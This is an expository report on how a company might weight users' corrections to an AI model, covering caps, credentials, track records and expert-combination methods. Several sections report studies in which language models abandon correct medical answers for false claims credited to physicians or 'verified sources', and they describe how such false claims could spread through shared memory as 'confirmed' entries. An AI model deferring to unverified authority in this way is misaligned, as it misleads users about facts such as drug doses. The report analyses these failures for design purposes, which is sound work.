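Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, dispute that simple averages are as good as they seem. They trace the puzzle to the way researchers usually produce combined forecasts, which leaves statistical tests with little power to detect that one combination is better than another. They say more efficient estimation can avoid this problem where it is feasible, and they illustrate this with daily financial returns, a much longer record than most users will ever give a company.

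The puzzle is a good reason to ignore small differences between users, but not large ones. A drug-information service may hear from both pharmacists and people who are guessing. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, weighting voters who differed that much raised accuracy by five percentage points. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance a plausible default when the weights are uncertain. A company could therefore sort users into a few broad classes and give everyone in a class the same weight until their records are long enough to tell them apart.

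### Where the weight acts

The log-odds formula fits most naturally with an acceptance threshold. The company adds up the votes and the term for the assistant's own answer, and includes the correction in a shared update only if the total reaches a threshold based on how harmful a mistake would be.

Weighting the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example, has a different effect. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so when examples contradict each other, the model tends to learn the proportions in which it saw them. Suppose ten users who are each right 70% of the time say a dose is 50 mg, one who is right 90% of the time says 5 mg, and no other dose is possible. Counting these as independent votes gives 50 mg a 99.8% chance of being right. But if engineers multiply each correction's loss by its log-odds weight, they push the model towards saying 50 mg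 79% of the time and 5 mg the other 21%. It would be better to count the votes first and train on the result.

Negative weights cause a further problem in training, because they reward the model without limit for making an answer less likely. Engineers would probably have to replace them with zero.

A weight can also affect the order in which an assistant retrieves entries from its memory. If the memory contains both doses, the two entries will match a patient's question about equally well, and the weight can put the more trusted one first. This matters less if the assistant reads several entries at once, because it will see both and have to choose between them itself.

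The safest use of weights is to decide which corrections a human reviews first, because a bad weight then only delays a correction or wastes a reviewer's time. The most trusted corrections often need review the least. Review is most useful when the total weight behind a correction is close to the acceptance threshold and many people will read the answer. Each review also produces a verified answer that the company can add to its users' track records.

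### Caps on one user's influence

The log-odds weight has no upper limit. A user who is right 99% of the time can outvote five users who are each right 70% of the time, and one who is right 99.9% of the time can outvote eight. Distinguishing those two experts would require a very long record.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that the mathematically optimal weights can cause problems in practice. It concludes that even weights that have upper and lower limits and contain random error can make up for almost any pattern of incompetence among the voters.

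Berend and Kontorovich's crude weight, p − ½, can never exceed ½. A user who is right 99% of the time counts for less than three users who are each right 70% of the time combined. This limit keeps the group from taking full advantage of one outstanding expert. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, if the company knows everyone's true accuracy, using this weight instead of log-odds raises the error rate by at most 1/16, or about six percentage points.

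A company could instead keep the log-odds formula and cap the weight at 2.20, which treats nobody as more than 90% accurate. When a 99% accurate user disagrees with three 70% accurate users, the three then outvote the expert, even though the expert has an 89% chance of being right. But the cap limits the harm from a stolen account or from a trusted user who decides to lie. In the dosing example, where the votes must add up to 4.50, it also means that changing the dose takes at least three accounts.

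However, one person may have many accounts. The starting assumption that fixed the vote among three users, with α at 7 and β at 3, would give every new account a weight of 0.85 before it had answered any questions. Setting α and β equal avoids this, because new accounts then start with a weight of zero.

### Scoring the entry instead of the user

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system at the software company SAP that scores each stored entry rather than the person who contributed it. With the contributor's approval, the system collects lessons that AI coding assistants have recorded while working with programmers. It rewrites them as questions and answers, screens them for security and privacy risks, and makes them available to other assistants. By 22 July 2026, it had processed 900 lessons and produced 1,144 entries for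 selected teams.

Each entry has a trust score from 0 to 10. A working example earns 2 points, and a note of any caveats earns 1. Recency earns 1 more point, which lasts for 30 days and then declines to zero at two years. Votes from AI agents can contribute up to 4 points and votes from people up to 2. Each identity gets one vote per entry in each of these two channels, and all votes within a channel count equally.

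For each channel, the system calculates

B = (vR + mC)/(v + m)

and multiplies B by the maximum number of points. Here v is the number of votes and R the share that are favourable. C is the share the system assumes before anyone votes, which is 0.5, and m sets how many real votes it takes to move far from that assumption. It is 10 for agents and 3 for people. The formula protects entries from a few early votes in much the same way as α and β protect a user's weight from a short record.

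In Dhanyamraju and Raghav's worked case, a recent entry with an example and caveats starts with a score of 7.0. It gets 4 points for those features and, before anyone has voted, 2 for agent votes and 1 for human votes. Three favourable agent votes raise the agent part to 2.46, and one favourable human vote raises the human part to 1.25. Together, the four votes raise the score by only 0.71, to 7.71.

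Complaints also lower the score slowly. A recent entry still scores 5.5 if ten agents and three people vote against it and nobody votes for it. A recent entry with no votes scores 4.0 if it lacks both an example and caveats. A well-presented false entry can therefore score higher than a plain but true one. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that the system may serve a wrong entry before enough negative feedback arrives, and they have not yet calibrated the score against success on coding tasks.

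The score may also have little effect. Coding assistants see it beside each entry, but the paper does not list it among the retrieval settings, which rank entries by how well they match the query. A low score would then matter only if the assistant reading it takes it into account.

Scoring entries has an advantage over weighting users because every vote is about the claim itself, and the company does not need to measure each voter's accuracy. But a new entry has no votes, and that is when the contributor's record would help most. The formula could use that record if C were the share of the contributor's earlier entries that had proved correct. All else being equal, a new entry would then start at 9.4 if its contributor had been right 90% of the time and at 5.2 if they had been right 20% of the time, and later votes would gradually outweigh that starting point.

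## Credentials, verified and merely claimed

A new user has no track record, so a company that wants to weight their first correction needs other evidence. A credential is the obvious candidate, because a licensing board has tested a pharmacist, for example, before they open an account.

The board attests only that this person completed certain training and passed certain examinations in a certain field by a certain date, and that the licence is still in force. It doesn't attest that they have kept up since, that they mean well, or that they know the answer to the question at hand. The date matters more than one might expect. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their years in practice. Longer-serving doctors did worse on every outcome in 32 of them, and better on every outcome in only one.

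All of this assumes that the person really holds the credential. Checking with the licensing board gives a company much stronger evidence of that than reading "I'm a pharmacist" in a chat. Suppose 10,000 people correct an assistant's drug doses, and 100 of them are pharmacists who all mention it. If 1% of the others falsely claim to be pharmacists, about half of the claims are false. That proportion will rise once people learn that the claim gives their corrections more weight.

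A proper check has to establish that the licence exists and belongs to the person opening the account. American clinicians have a National Provider Identifier (NPI), but anyone can look it up in a public directory, so typing in a doctor's NPI proves very little by itself.

### How models respond to a title

Language models already give weight to titles, whether or not anyone has checked them. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured this in eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams, and added a line to each question saying that a person of a given rank thought the answer was, for example, B. On medical questions this person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.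 The law and algebra questions used similar ranks, up to a senior legal counsel and a professor respectively. The line never gave a reason, so on a given question only the person's rank changed.

The paper highlights a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, one of the medical datasets. With no added line, the model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly. A wrong answer from the first-year student lowered this by 1.9 percentage points, from the third-year student by 3.3, from the resident by 9.3, and from the physician by 35.6. The physician's wrong answers left the model below 19%, worse than guessing among four options. When the physician endorsed the right answer, the score rose to 92.4%.

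The physician, who had the highest title of the four, was also the only one whose wrong answers made the model more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and low when it favours one of them. Entropy fell by 0.261 when the physician was wrong and rose slightly when any of the other three was wrong.

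The pattern is less consistent on the algebra questions, where Qwen-2.5-14B did better with a wrong endorsement than with none, even when the endorser was a professor. A wrong hint should not help, so the extra line must have affected the model in some way unrelated to authority. Several models also scored close to chance on algebra even without an endorsement. The experiment read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the reasoning models apparently did no reasoning before answering. This weakens the claim by Mammen and colleagues that reasoning offers little protection.

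Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used only questions that the models had first answered correctly, which avoided one of these problems. They tested three small models on the same medical ladder, and the physician's wrong hint did the most damage in all three. This is useful support, although two of the researchers worked on both papers.

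### Claiming a title for oneself

In both experiments the title belonged to a third party. Users who correct an assistant usually claim a title of their own, and models often treat such claims quite differently.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared verified and claimed authority in eight models. They asked trivia questions and added the same wrong answer in one of two ways, either attributing it to "the verified source" or having the user claim to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of it. The table shows how many percentage points each version changed the share of wrong answers by in five of the models.

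| Model | "Verified source" | Self-described expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |

In Kumar and Chopra's tests, the three commercial models almost completely ignored the self-described expert, but two of them often followed the verified expert source. The three open models showed a smaller gap or none. The wording could explain part of the difference, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". But Kumar and Chopra also ran a version that used identical wording for the claim and attributed it to either a verified expert source or the user. A gap of 20 to 50 points remained in the three open models they tested this way.

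To find the cause, they then calculated two directions from the models' internal activations, one associated with endorsement by a source and the other with endorsement by a user. Removing the source direction in these three models cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources.

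Two other studies found that a user's own claim to expertise makes little difference to how models answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. Accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points between users who called themselves experts in the subject and users who said they were not, but crediting a wrong answer to an outside expert lowered it by 16 points. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models agreed with users' false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Claiming to be advanced rather than a beginner changed that rate by at most 4.4% in any model.

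Medicine seems to be different. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a real correction. The researchers asked five open models 500 medical questions, kept the correct answers, and had a simulated user dispute them with a false claim. The user posed as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson. The models gave in to 9.01% of the false claims from supposed physicians and 5.05% of those from supposed laypeople. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in to a physician were 2.62 times the odds of giving in to a layperson.

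The models gave in to medical students 8.15% of the time and to nurses only 5.77%, although a nurse usually holds a licence and a student does not. Two of the five models deferred more to the student than to the physician. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the overall rate of giving in only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

The timing of the claim explains at most part of why a title mattered here and not in the trivia experiments, because Ping and colleagues found a similar though smaller effect when the false claim came with the original question. The specific title may matter, since "board-certified physician" is more specific than "expert in this area". Or models may have learned from medical writing to treat doctors' opinions as decisive. None of these studies separates the last two possibilities.

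Some deference to physicians is reasonable, and the gain from a physician's right answers on MedQA shows how much a model could benefit from it, but the model cannot check whether a user is a physician.

### From a typed title to a shared update

An unverified title can affect a shared update even when the company gives every user the same weight. Suppose 1,000 users each dispute a correct medical answer with a false claim. At the rates Ping and colleagues measured, the models would give in about 90 times if the users all called themselves physicians and about 51 times if they called themselves laypeople. If the company trains on conversations in which the assistant accepted a correction, or lets the assistant save accepted corrections to shared memory, false claims from self-described physicians will enter the training data or memory almost 80% more often than those from self-described laypeople.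 The company won't see this effect in its weighting formula, because it comes from the model's judgement.

Shared memory could make the problem worse. Suppose an assistant accepts a false dose from a self-described pharmacist and saves it as "Confirmed by a pharmacist: 50 mg". The next user's assistant then treats the note as a source rather than a user's claim. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 resisted self-described experts but often followed verified sources, so they might reject a claim in one conversation and accept it in another once another model had accepted it and saved it as confirmed. Kumar and Chopra did not test a working memory system, but they placed false endorsements in a block of text that looked like a retrieved document. Removing the source direction reduced agreement with those endorsements by about 20 to 31 points in four open models.

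A company can reduce the risk by deleting users' descriptions of themselves before a model decides whether to accept a correction. If it has verified a credential, it can record that in a separate field that users cannot edit. It could also have the model judge each correction twice, with and without the user's title, and send the correction to a person if the verdicts differ.

Deleting the title may not be enough, because people can also sound like experts. Mammen and colleagues had models process correct answers written in expert and novice styles, with no titles attached, and calculated the average difference in internal activations between the two. Subtracting this difference while a model was answering made the model less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement. Expert style and expert titles therefore seem to act partly through the same internal mechanisms. If so, a user who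 writes fluently about pharmacology may get some of the extra deference without claiming a credential, though the experiment did not test this directly.

### A larger update for experts

Alternatively, the company can decide who counts as an expert and set the difference in weight itself. A search tool called Spoke did this openly. *Practical User Feedback-driven Internal Search Using Online Learning to Rank* (Samdani, Rappolt and colleagues, 2019) describes how companies used Spoke to answer employees' questions from a library of internal articles. Each company appointed a few experts to help its staff. Their credential was this job, which their employer could easily confirm.

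If an employee asked how to reach the office network and rejected the article Spoke offered, an expert could reply with the right article or write one. Spoke stored the question with both articles, recording the first as a wrong answer and the second as a right one. When someone later asked a similar question, Spoke scored each article on how well its text matched, added credit for similar questions it had answered, and subtracted a penalty for similar questions on which users had rejected it.

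The expert's reply added more to the stored weight than the employee's rejection did. Samdani and colleagues justified this by saying that, in practice, experts' opinions were worth more. They chose the two amounts, along with several other settings, by trying values on data from four client companies and keeping those that gave the best search results. They did not report the amounts.

Spoke also counted only the five most similar past questions on each side when scoring an article, so that staff could replace an outdated article after a reasonable number of corrections. This only partly limited the influence of past feedback, because repeated feedback on the same question kept adding to that question's weight.

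In a test on records from twelve client companies, learning from feedback raised Spoke's average F1 score from 0.710 to 0.769. F1 combines the share of returned articles that were right with the share of right articles that were returned. Samdani and colleagues compared learning only with no learning, and never tested Spoke with equal updates for experts and employees, so the experts' larger updates may have contributed a lot or nothing to the gain. The test also could not have caught an expert's mistake, because it counted any article an expert had replied with as the right answer.

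### Services that verify clinicians

Since 2025, several American medical services have checked credentials far more carefully than a chatbot can, but mostly to decide who may use them. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from medical literature, asks for an NPI and verifies the person's identity through secondary information, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Students have no NPI, so the CU Anschutz Library tells them to enter their school and graduation date instead. Verified users of the same service can therefore differ widely in professional standing.

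OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* page describes a stricter check. Physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists need both an NPI and a licence that an outside company can verify. Their corrections would be the easiest to weight by credential, but OpenAI's policy is not to train its models on anything they share in ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, which says it turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. A physician who helps write a rubric can influence how OpenAI judges many answers, which may matter more than correcting a dose in a single answer.

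Doximity, a professional network for doctors, comes closest to combining verified credentials with review of answers given to real users. Its PeerCheck programme invites physicians to review AI answers to other members' questions in their own areas. Doximity puts reviewers' names at the top of answers they have validated, which puts their reputations at risk, and shows when the answers were last reviewed. It also takes responsibility for the published answer, so reviewers don't risk a lawsuit.

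Mullie, Doximity's head of clinical AI, reports in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (2026) that more than 11,000 physicians have contributed over 50,000 reviews. He describes these reviews, automated checks and rubrics written by physicians as a single evaluation loop that defines training rewards. The physicians' judgements therefore appear to reach the model that everyone uses. He does not say that any reviewer counts for more than another.

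Doximity would find it hard to tell its reviewers apart by accuracy, because they average between four and five reviews each. Even if the company had a verified answer for every review, which is unlikely, four or five would be too few to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. Some questions have no verified answer. A physician at Fox Chase Cancer Center was among the early PeerCheck reviewers who judged difficult questions that no formal guideline covers. On such questions, a credential in the right specialty may be the best evidence available.

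Nobody outside Doximity can tell how much the reviews have improved the answers. In a blinded audit, physicians rated 50 of the system's real clinical interactions 4.6 out of 5 on average, but Mullie reports no comparison with a version trained without the reviews. He calls the results preliminary.

### The Essjay affair

A community that gives influence to unchecked credentials can be deceived, as Wikipedia's editors learned in 2007. In 2006, *The New Yorker* had profiled Essjay, one of the site's most active administrators, and described him as a tenured professor of religion with a doctorate in theology and a degree in canon law. The magazine later published a correction. Essjay was Ryan Jordan, who was 24, had no advanced degree and had never taught.

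Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, at first treated the invented professor as a pseudonym and said he had no problem with it. He had recently appointed Jordan to the committee that settles disputes between editors. Wales changed his mind when he learned that Jordan had used the false credentials in arguments about articles, and asked him to give up his positions. In one, Jordan had defended *Catholicism for Dummies* as a source by saying he often assigned it to his students and would stake his doctorate on it.

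Anyone who disagreed could have opened the book and argued about whether it was right. Claiming to be a professor was a way to avoid that argument. A medical title typed to a chatbot serves the same purpose, although Wikipedia's other editors could argue back in public for as long as they liked.

Jordan also had a real record of thousands of edits under one name, which anyone could inspect. The false degrees are a good reason to doubt his integrity, but they don't show that those edits were bad. A scheme that counted credentials only if they were verified would have given him no weight for the doctorate, but he would have kept whatever weight his edits justified.

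Wales proposed that Wikipedia verify the credentials of editors who chose to rely on them, but the editors did not adopt the idea. Verification would have exposed the lie, but it would not have settled whether a real professor was right about the book. Editors may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a later section describes ways to prove a credential without revealing a name.

### What a credential adds to a record

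If a company has both a user's credential and their track record, it can use the formula for short records in the previous section to work out how much information the credential still adds. The company treats the credential as a starting assumption and gradually replaces it with evidence from the user's answers to check questions.

Suppose the company has tested a sample of pharmacists and found that they are right about doses 90% of the time, compared with 70% for other users. It can start each verified pharmacist's record with nine imaginary right answers and one wrong one, and everyone else's with seven right and three wrong. The table shows the weights of a pharmacist and another user who then get the same results.

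| Check questions answered correctly | Verified pharmacist | Other user |
|---|---|---|
| None asked yet | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| 80 of 100 | 1.44 | 1.33 |

At the start, the licence adds 1.35 to a user's weight. After a hundred questions it adds about 0.11, which would rarely change a decision. How quickly this effect fades depends on how sure the company is of its starting assumption. If pharmacists differ little from one another, their shared average should count for more than ten imaginary answers, and the licence will matter for longer. The same is true if the check questions cover only common drugs, since a user who does well on those may still know much less than a pharmacist about rare ones.

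The 90% in this example is invented, and a company would have to measure the real figure. Neither Mullie nor OpenAI reports how often verified clinicians are right when they disagree with the model, or whether their credentials still predict accuracy among people with equally good records. Accuracy in disagreements matters because a correction is useful only if the user is right where the assistant is wrong. According to OpenAI, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' product scored higher than physicians on a benchmark of clinical tasks. The physicians worked in their own specialties, with unlimited time and access to the web.

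OpenAI built that benchmark itself, and an average score does not show who is right in a particular disagreement. A physician who scores lower overall may still catch errors that the model makes repeatedly. But the result makes it risky to assume a licence alone justifies overruling the assistant.

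## Track record against verified answers

A licence matters less as a user's own results accumulate. The company can get those results by asking users questions whose answers it already knows, waiting for events to settle their claims, or paying someone to check a random sample of the corrections they have already sent.

### Where the verified answers come from

Check questions work best when people can't tell them from ordinary ones. The astronomers behind Space Warps, a website where volunteers search telescope images for gravitational lenses, took care to disguise theirs. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of something behind it into arcs or extra images. In the site's first project, about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million judgements on some 430,000 images.

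In *Space Warps*, Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) describe mixing in images with known answers. Some were real survey images with a simulated lens added, and others were real images in which experts had found no lens. Newcomers saw about two of these in every five images. The share then fell in steps to one in ten and stayed there to keep volunteers alert. After each one, a message told volunteers whether they had been right, so the same images both trained and tested them.

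An AI company can't copy this design exactly. To find out whether users notice wrong drug doses, it would have to show them wrong doses, and someone might act on one before the message appeared. It could instead invite users to a separate review task and warn them that some answers are false. But people may be more careful in a review than when they correct an assistant in passing, which would inflate their scores.

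Checking corrections against later outcomes avoids this problem and costs less. These outcomes include whether a program passes its tests and whether a refund arrives. The company only has to store each correction until the outcome is known, but many subjects never produce a clear outcome.

In an audit, the company picks corrections at random and a specialist checks them. This measures users on the corrections they chose to make, including those that no later event would settle. But audits are slow and expensive. If a user sends 200 corrections a year and the company audits one in ten, it has 20 results after a year. Audits also miss the wrong answers that a user read and let pass, which check questions can reveal.

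### From a score to an estimate

Suppose a user has been right k times out of m. The standard way to estimate their accuracy is the Beta-Binomial model. Before seeing any results, the company treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After the results, the probability that the user's accuracy is p is proportional to

pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

This is a Beta distribution with mean (k + 1)/(m + 2). Using this mean is the same adjustment as setting α and β to 1 in the formula for short records.

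A user with five correct answers out of five has a mean estimated accuracy of 6/7, or 0.86, and a user with 90 out of 100 has 91/102, or 0.89. These means are close, but the first user's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to nearly 100%, while the second's is plausibly between about 83% and 94%. A user who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five out of five.

That 17% is a bigger problem in a large crowd. The table shows how many users of each kind would have a perfect score in a crowd of 1,000 ordinary users, who are right 70% of the time, and 50 excellent ones, who are right 95% of the time.

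| Check questions | Ordinary users with a perfect score | Excellent users with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 168 | 39 |
| 10 | 28 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 18 |

After five questions, four out of five perfect scorers are ordinary users who got lucky. The average accuracy of all perfect scorers is 75%, not the 86% implied by the uniform prior. The 86% figure is too high because the uniform prior assumes that excellent users are much more common than they are. The starting assumption described earlier, based on how accuracy actually varies among users, corrects this.

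Space Warps kept two estimates for each volunteer, the share of simulated lenses they spotted and the share of empty images they passed over. Both started at 50%, so a newcomer's judgements had no effect until some results came in. Marshall and colleagues also smoothed early results by adding one, much as the uniform prior does. They assumed that one image in 5,000 contained a lens, updated that probability after each judgement, and accepted an image as a candidate when it passed 95%. If every volunteer were right 75% of the time on both kinds of image, an image would need eleven consecutive votes for a lens to pass that threshold, or six if they were right 90% of the time.

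### Hard questions

A raw score is unfair to people who take on difficult questions. Suppose a pharmacist is right about 95% of easy questions and 73% of hard ones, and a layperson is right about 88% and 50%. The pharmacist is better at both. But a pharmacist may not bother to correct obvious slips. If 80% of the pharmacist's corrections concern hard questions, compared with 10% of the layperson's, their overall scores are 77% and 84%, and the layperson gets the higher weight.

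Educational testing has a standard remedy, the Rasch model, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty:

log odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The figures above fit this model if the pharmacist has an ability of 2 and the layperson 1, and if easy questions have a difficulty of −1 and hard ones 1. When a question has two possible answers, ability minus difficulty also equals the log-odds weight that the user's vote should get. The pharmacist's vote therefore gets a weight of 3 on an easy question and 1 on a hard one, while the layperson's gets 2 and 0.

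To fit the model, the company needs different users to answer some of the same questions. If pharmacists answered only hard questions and laypeople only easy ones, the company could not tell whether the pharmacists' mistakes came from the difficulty of the questions or from a lack of skill. It can create this overlap by asking everyone the same few check questions.

The first Space Warps project assumed that all lenses were equally hard for a given volunteer to spot, however faint they were. A later search, which began in April 2018, used both easy and hard simulated lenses. According to *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020), volunteers identified most of the easy ones. They also found 49 of 52 already known real lenses, and the three they missed were all hard.

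Difficulty matters even more when a model chooses which items people label. *Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms*, a 2025 workshop paper on image classification, proposes sending annotators the images about which the model is least confident. Annotators then vote on the label, with votes weighted by their past accuracy and by feedback from other annotators. If people also find these images hard, their track records will understate their accuracy on ordinary images. The paper's simulation can't show this effect because its annotators' chance of error depends only on an image's true category.

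### Updating weights after every answer

The company can also adjust users' weights directly as verified answers arrive, without first estimating each user's accuracy. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) presents a method of this kind for combining prediction programs, and the method works equally well with people.

Each of N users starts with a weight of 1. For every question with two possible answers, all the users vote, and the company adopts the answer with more total weight. The company then learns the correct answer. If the adopted answer was wrong, the company multiplies the weight of everyone who voted for it by 1 − e, where e is a number such as 0.1.

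The proof that this works is short. Whenever the group makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That half shrinks by a fraction e, so the total shrinks by at least a fraction e/2. After M group mistakes, the total is at most N(1 − e/2)ᴹ. The best user has made only m mistakes and still has a weight of at least (1 − e)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. Solving for M gives

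M ≤ (ln N + m ln(1/(1 − e))) / ln(1/(1 − e/2))

A simpler and slightly looser bound holds when e is no more than ½:

M ≤ 2(1 + e)m + (2 ln N)/e

With 1,000 users, e = 0.1 and a best user who makes 10 mistakes, this comes to 22 + 138, or about 160 mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth's original formula gives 155.

Whether a bound of 160 mistakes is good depends on the number of questions. Over 10,000 questions it would mean an error rate of at most 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for the best user. Over 200 questions it would be almost worthless. Most of the 160 comes from having to find the best user among a thousand, and this part grows slowly with the size of the crowd. A million users would raise the bound only to about 298. The bound is lower if several users are good. If 100 of the 1,000 make no more than 10 mistakes each, Littlestone and Warmuth's formula gives about 65.

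Unlike the argument for log-odds weights, this proof does not assume that users make independent errors, so it holds even if hundreds of users copy one another. It also assumes nothing about how the questions arise. But it guarantees only that the group makes at most about twice as many mistakes as its best member. If the best user is wrong a third of the time, the group could be wrong most of the time and still be within the bound.

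Littlestone and Warmuth remove the factor of two by choosing an answer at random, with each answer's probability proportional to the total weight of the users who gave it. The expected error rate can then get arbitrarily close to the best user's in the long run. However, a company probably wouldn't choose a drug dose this way.

Another version of the method is for people whose skill changes. In this version, the company stops reducing a user's weight once it falls below a set fraction of the average weight. A user who was wrong for months can then regain influence fairly quickly when others start making more mistakes.

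The guarantee assumes that every user answers every question, which no company could expect. Someone who never answers makes no mistakes, so they would count as the best user. The proof also fails, because if only 10 of 1,000 users vote on a question, a group mistake reduces the weights of at most those 10, and the total weight may hardly fall.

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues give a method for weighting experts who sometimes abstain. It treats the experts who answer a question as if they were the whole group, adjusting their weights relative to one another while keeping their combined weight the same. The weights of those who abstain do not change. Since there may be no expert who answered every question, the paper compares the result with the best fixed mixture of experts, counting only the members who answered each question.

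The guarantee is weaker when users skip many questions. In one version of the method, users give probabilities, and the penalty on each question is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Suppose there are 1,000 users and the best mixture gives equal weight to ten pharmacists among them. If all ten answered every question, the group's total penalty would exceed the mixture's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. If only one of the ten answered each question, the limit would be ten times as high, at about 46.

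Both methods also need a verified answer to every question from which they learn.

### Evidence that track records help

Space Warps weighted volunteers by their results and recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses, with very few false alarms. Marshall and colleagues then reran the analysis as if every volunteer were right 75% of the time. With these equal weights, the system always found less than 80% of the simulated lenses in the first stage of the search, and less than 60% in the harder second stage. They made this comparison on the same known images they had used to set the weights, so it probably overstates the benefit of weighting.

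They also tried recalculating everything at the end, using each volunteer's complete record to weight even their earliest judgements. In the second stage, this appeared to recover some lenses that the running calculation had missed, but the evidence was marginal because that stage had only 152 simulated lenses. A company could similarly reconsider a newcomer's early corrections once it knows how accurate that person is.

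The classical model, a method for combining expert opinion, has been used for much longer. Roger Cooke and colleagues first proposed it in 1988. Organisations use it to estimate quantities they can't measure in time, such as the effects of a volcanic eruption. Experts give a range instead of a single answer, both for each quantity and for a set of check questions from their field.

The Classical Model gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. If the truth falls outside seven of an expert's ten 90% ranges, for example, the score is very low, because that would happen by chance only about nine times in a million. The second, information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold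 get no weight. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding" to carry out.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 check questions. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights with 80% of the check questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But its advantage was much smaller on new questions, where the typical ratio of the performance-weighted group's score to the equally weighted group's was 1.44, compared with 3.36 on the original questions.

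On new questions, the weighted groups' statistical accuracy scores were about 75% of the equally weighted groups' scores, but the weighted groups did better overall because their ranges were about twice as informative. That may be a good trade for someone who needs a usable estimate of a risk, but a company choosing between 5 mg and 50 mg cares more about which answer is right. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, covering 62 studies, is more relevant to that choice. Colson and Cooke report that it found the truth closer to the weighted group's central estimate in 74% of tests on new questions. The 75 million tests reused the same few thousand expert judgements in different combinations, so their number overstates the amount of evidence.

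Critics have doubted that the advantage of performance weights extends to new questions. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen raised the issue in 2008 by leaving out one check question at a time and predicting it with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then to 40 and found none.

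Cooke replies that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If we leave out one tail, the record favours the first expert by four to one, and their combined forecast gives tails a probability of only 32%. The test then scores that forecast on the tail we removed. This bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because the two experts err so far in opposite directions. Holding back a fifth of the questions reduces the problem, but Colson and Cooke still judged the results with a scoring system that Cooke invented and that also sets the weights.

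The benefit of weighting experts by track record varied widely. In one study the weighted group scored more than seven times as high as the equally weighted one on new questions, and in another it scored less than half as high. Neither the number of experts nor the number of check questions predicted which studies would do well. The best predictor was the statistical accuracy of the best expert, with a rank correlation of 0.50. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these 33 studies were statistically accurate.

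This fits the earlier advice to ignore small differences between people but not large ones. Large differences would also be harder to find among an assistant's users than they were in Cooke's panels, where every expert answered nearly all the check questions.

### The corrections that never get checked

A track record is a safe guide only to questions like the ones that produced it. Space Warps could test this because other astronomers had already found 59 real lenses in the area it searched. *Space Warps II. New Gravitational Lens Candidates from the CFHTLS* (2015) reports that volunteers recovered 39 of them (66%) in the first stage and 34 (58%) after the second, compared with about 90% of the simulated lenses.

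Marshall and colleagues had expected some drop. They left out simulated lenses that would be hard to spot, because clear examples teach better, and warned that the system would probably find a smaller share of real lenses. The later search that found 49 of 52 known lenses included hard simulated ones. But it also used different images, and those 52 lenses were among the training images, so harder check questions may not explain the improvement.

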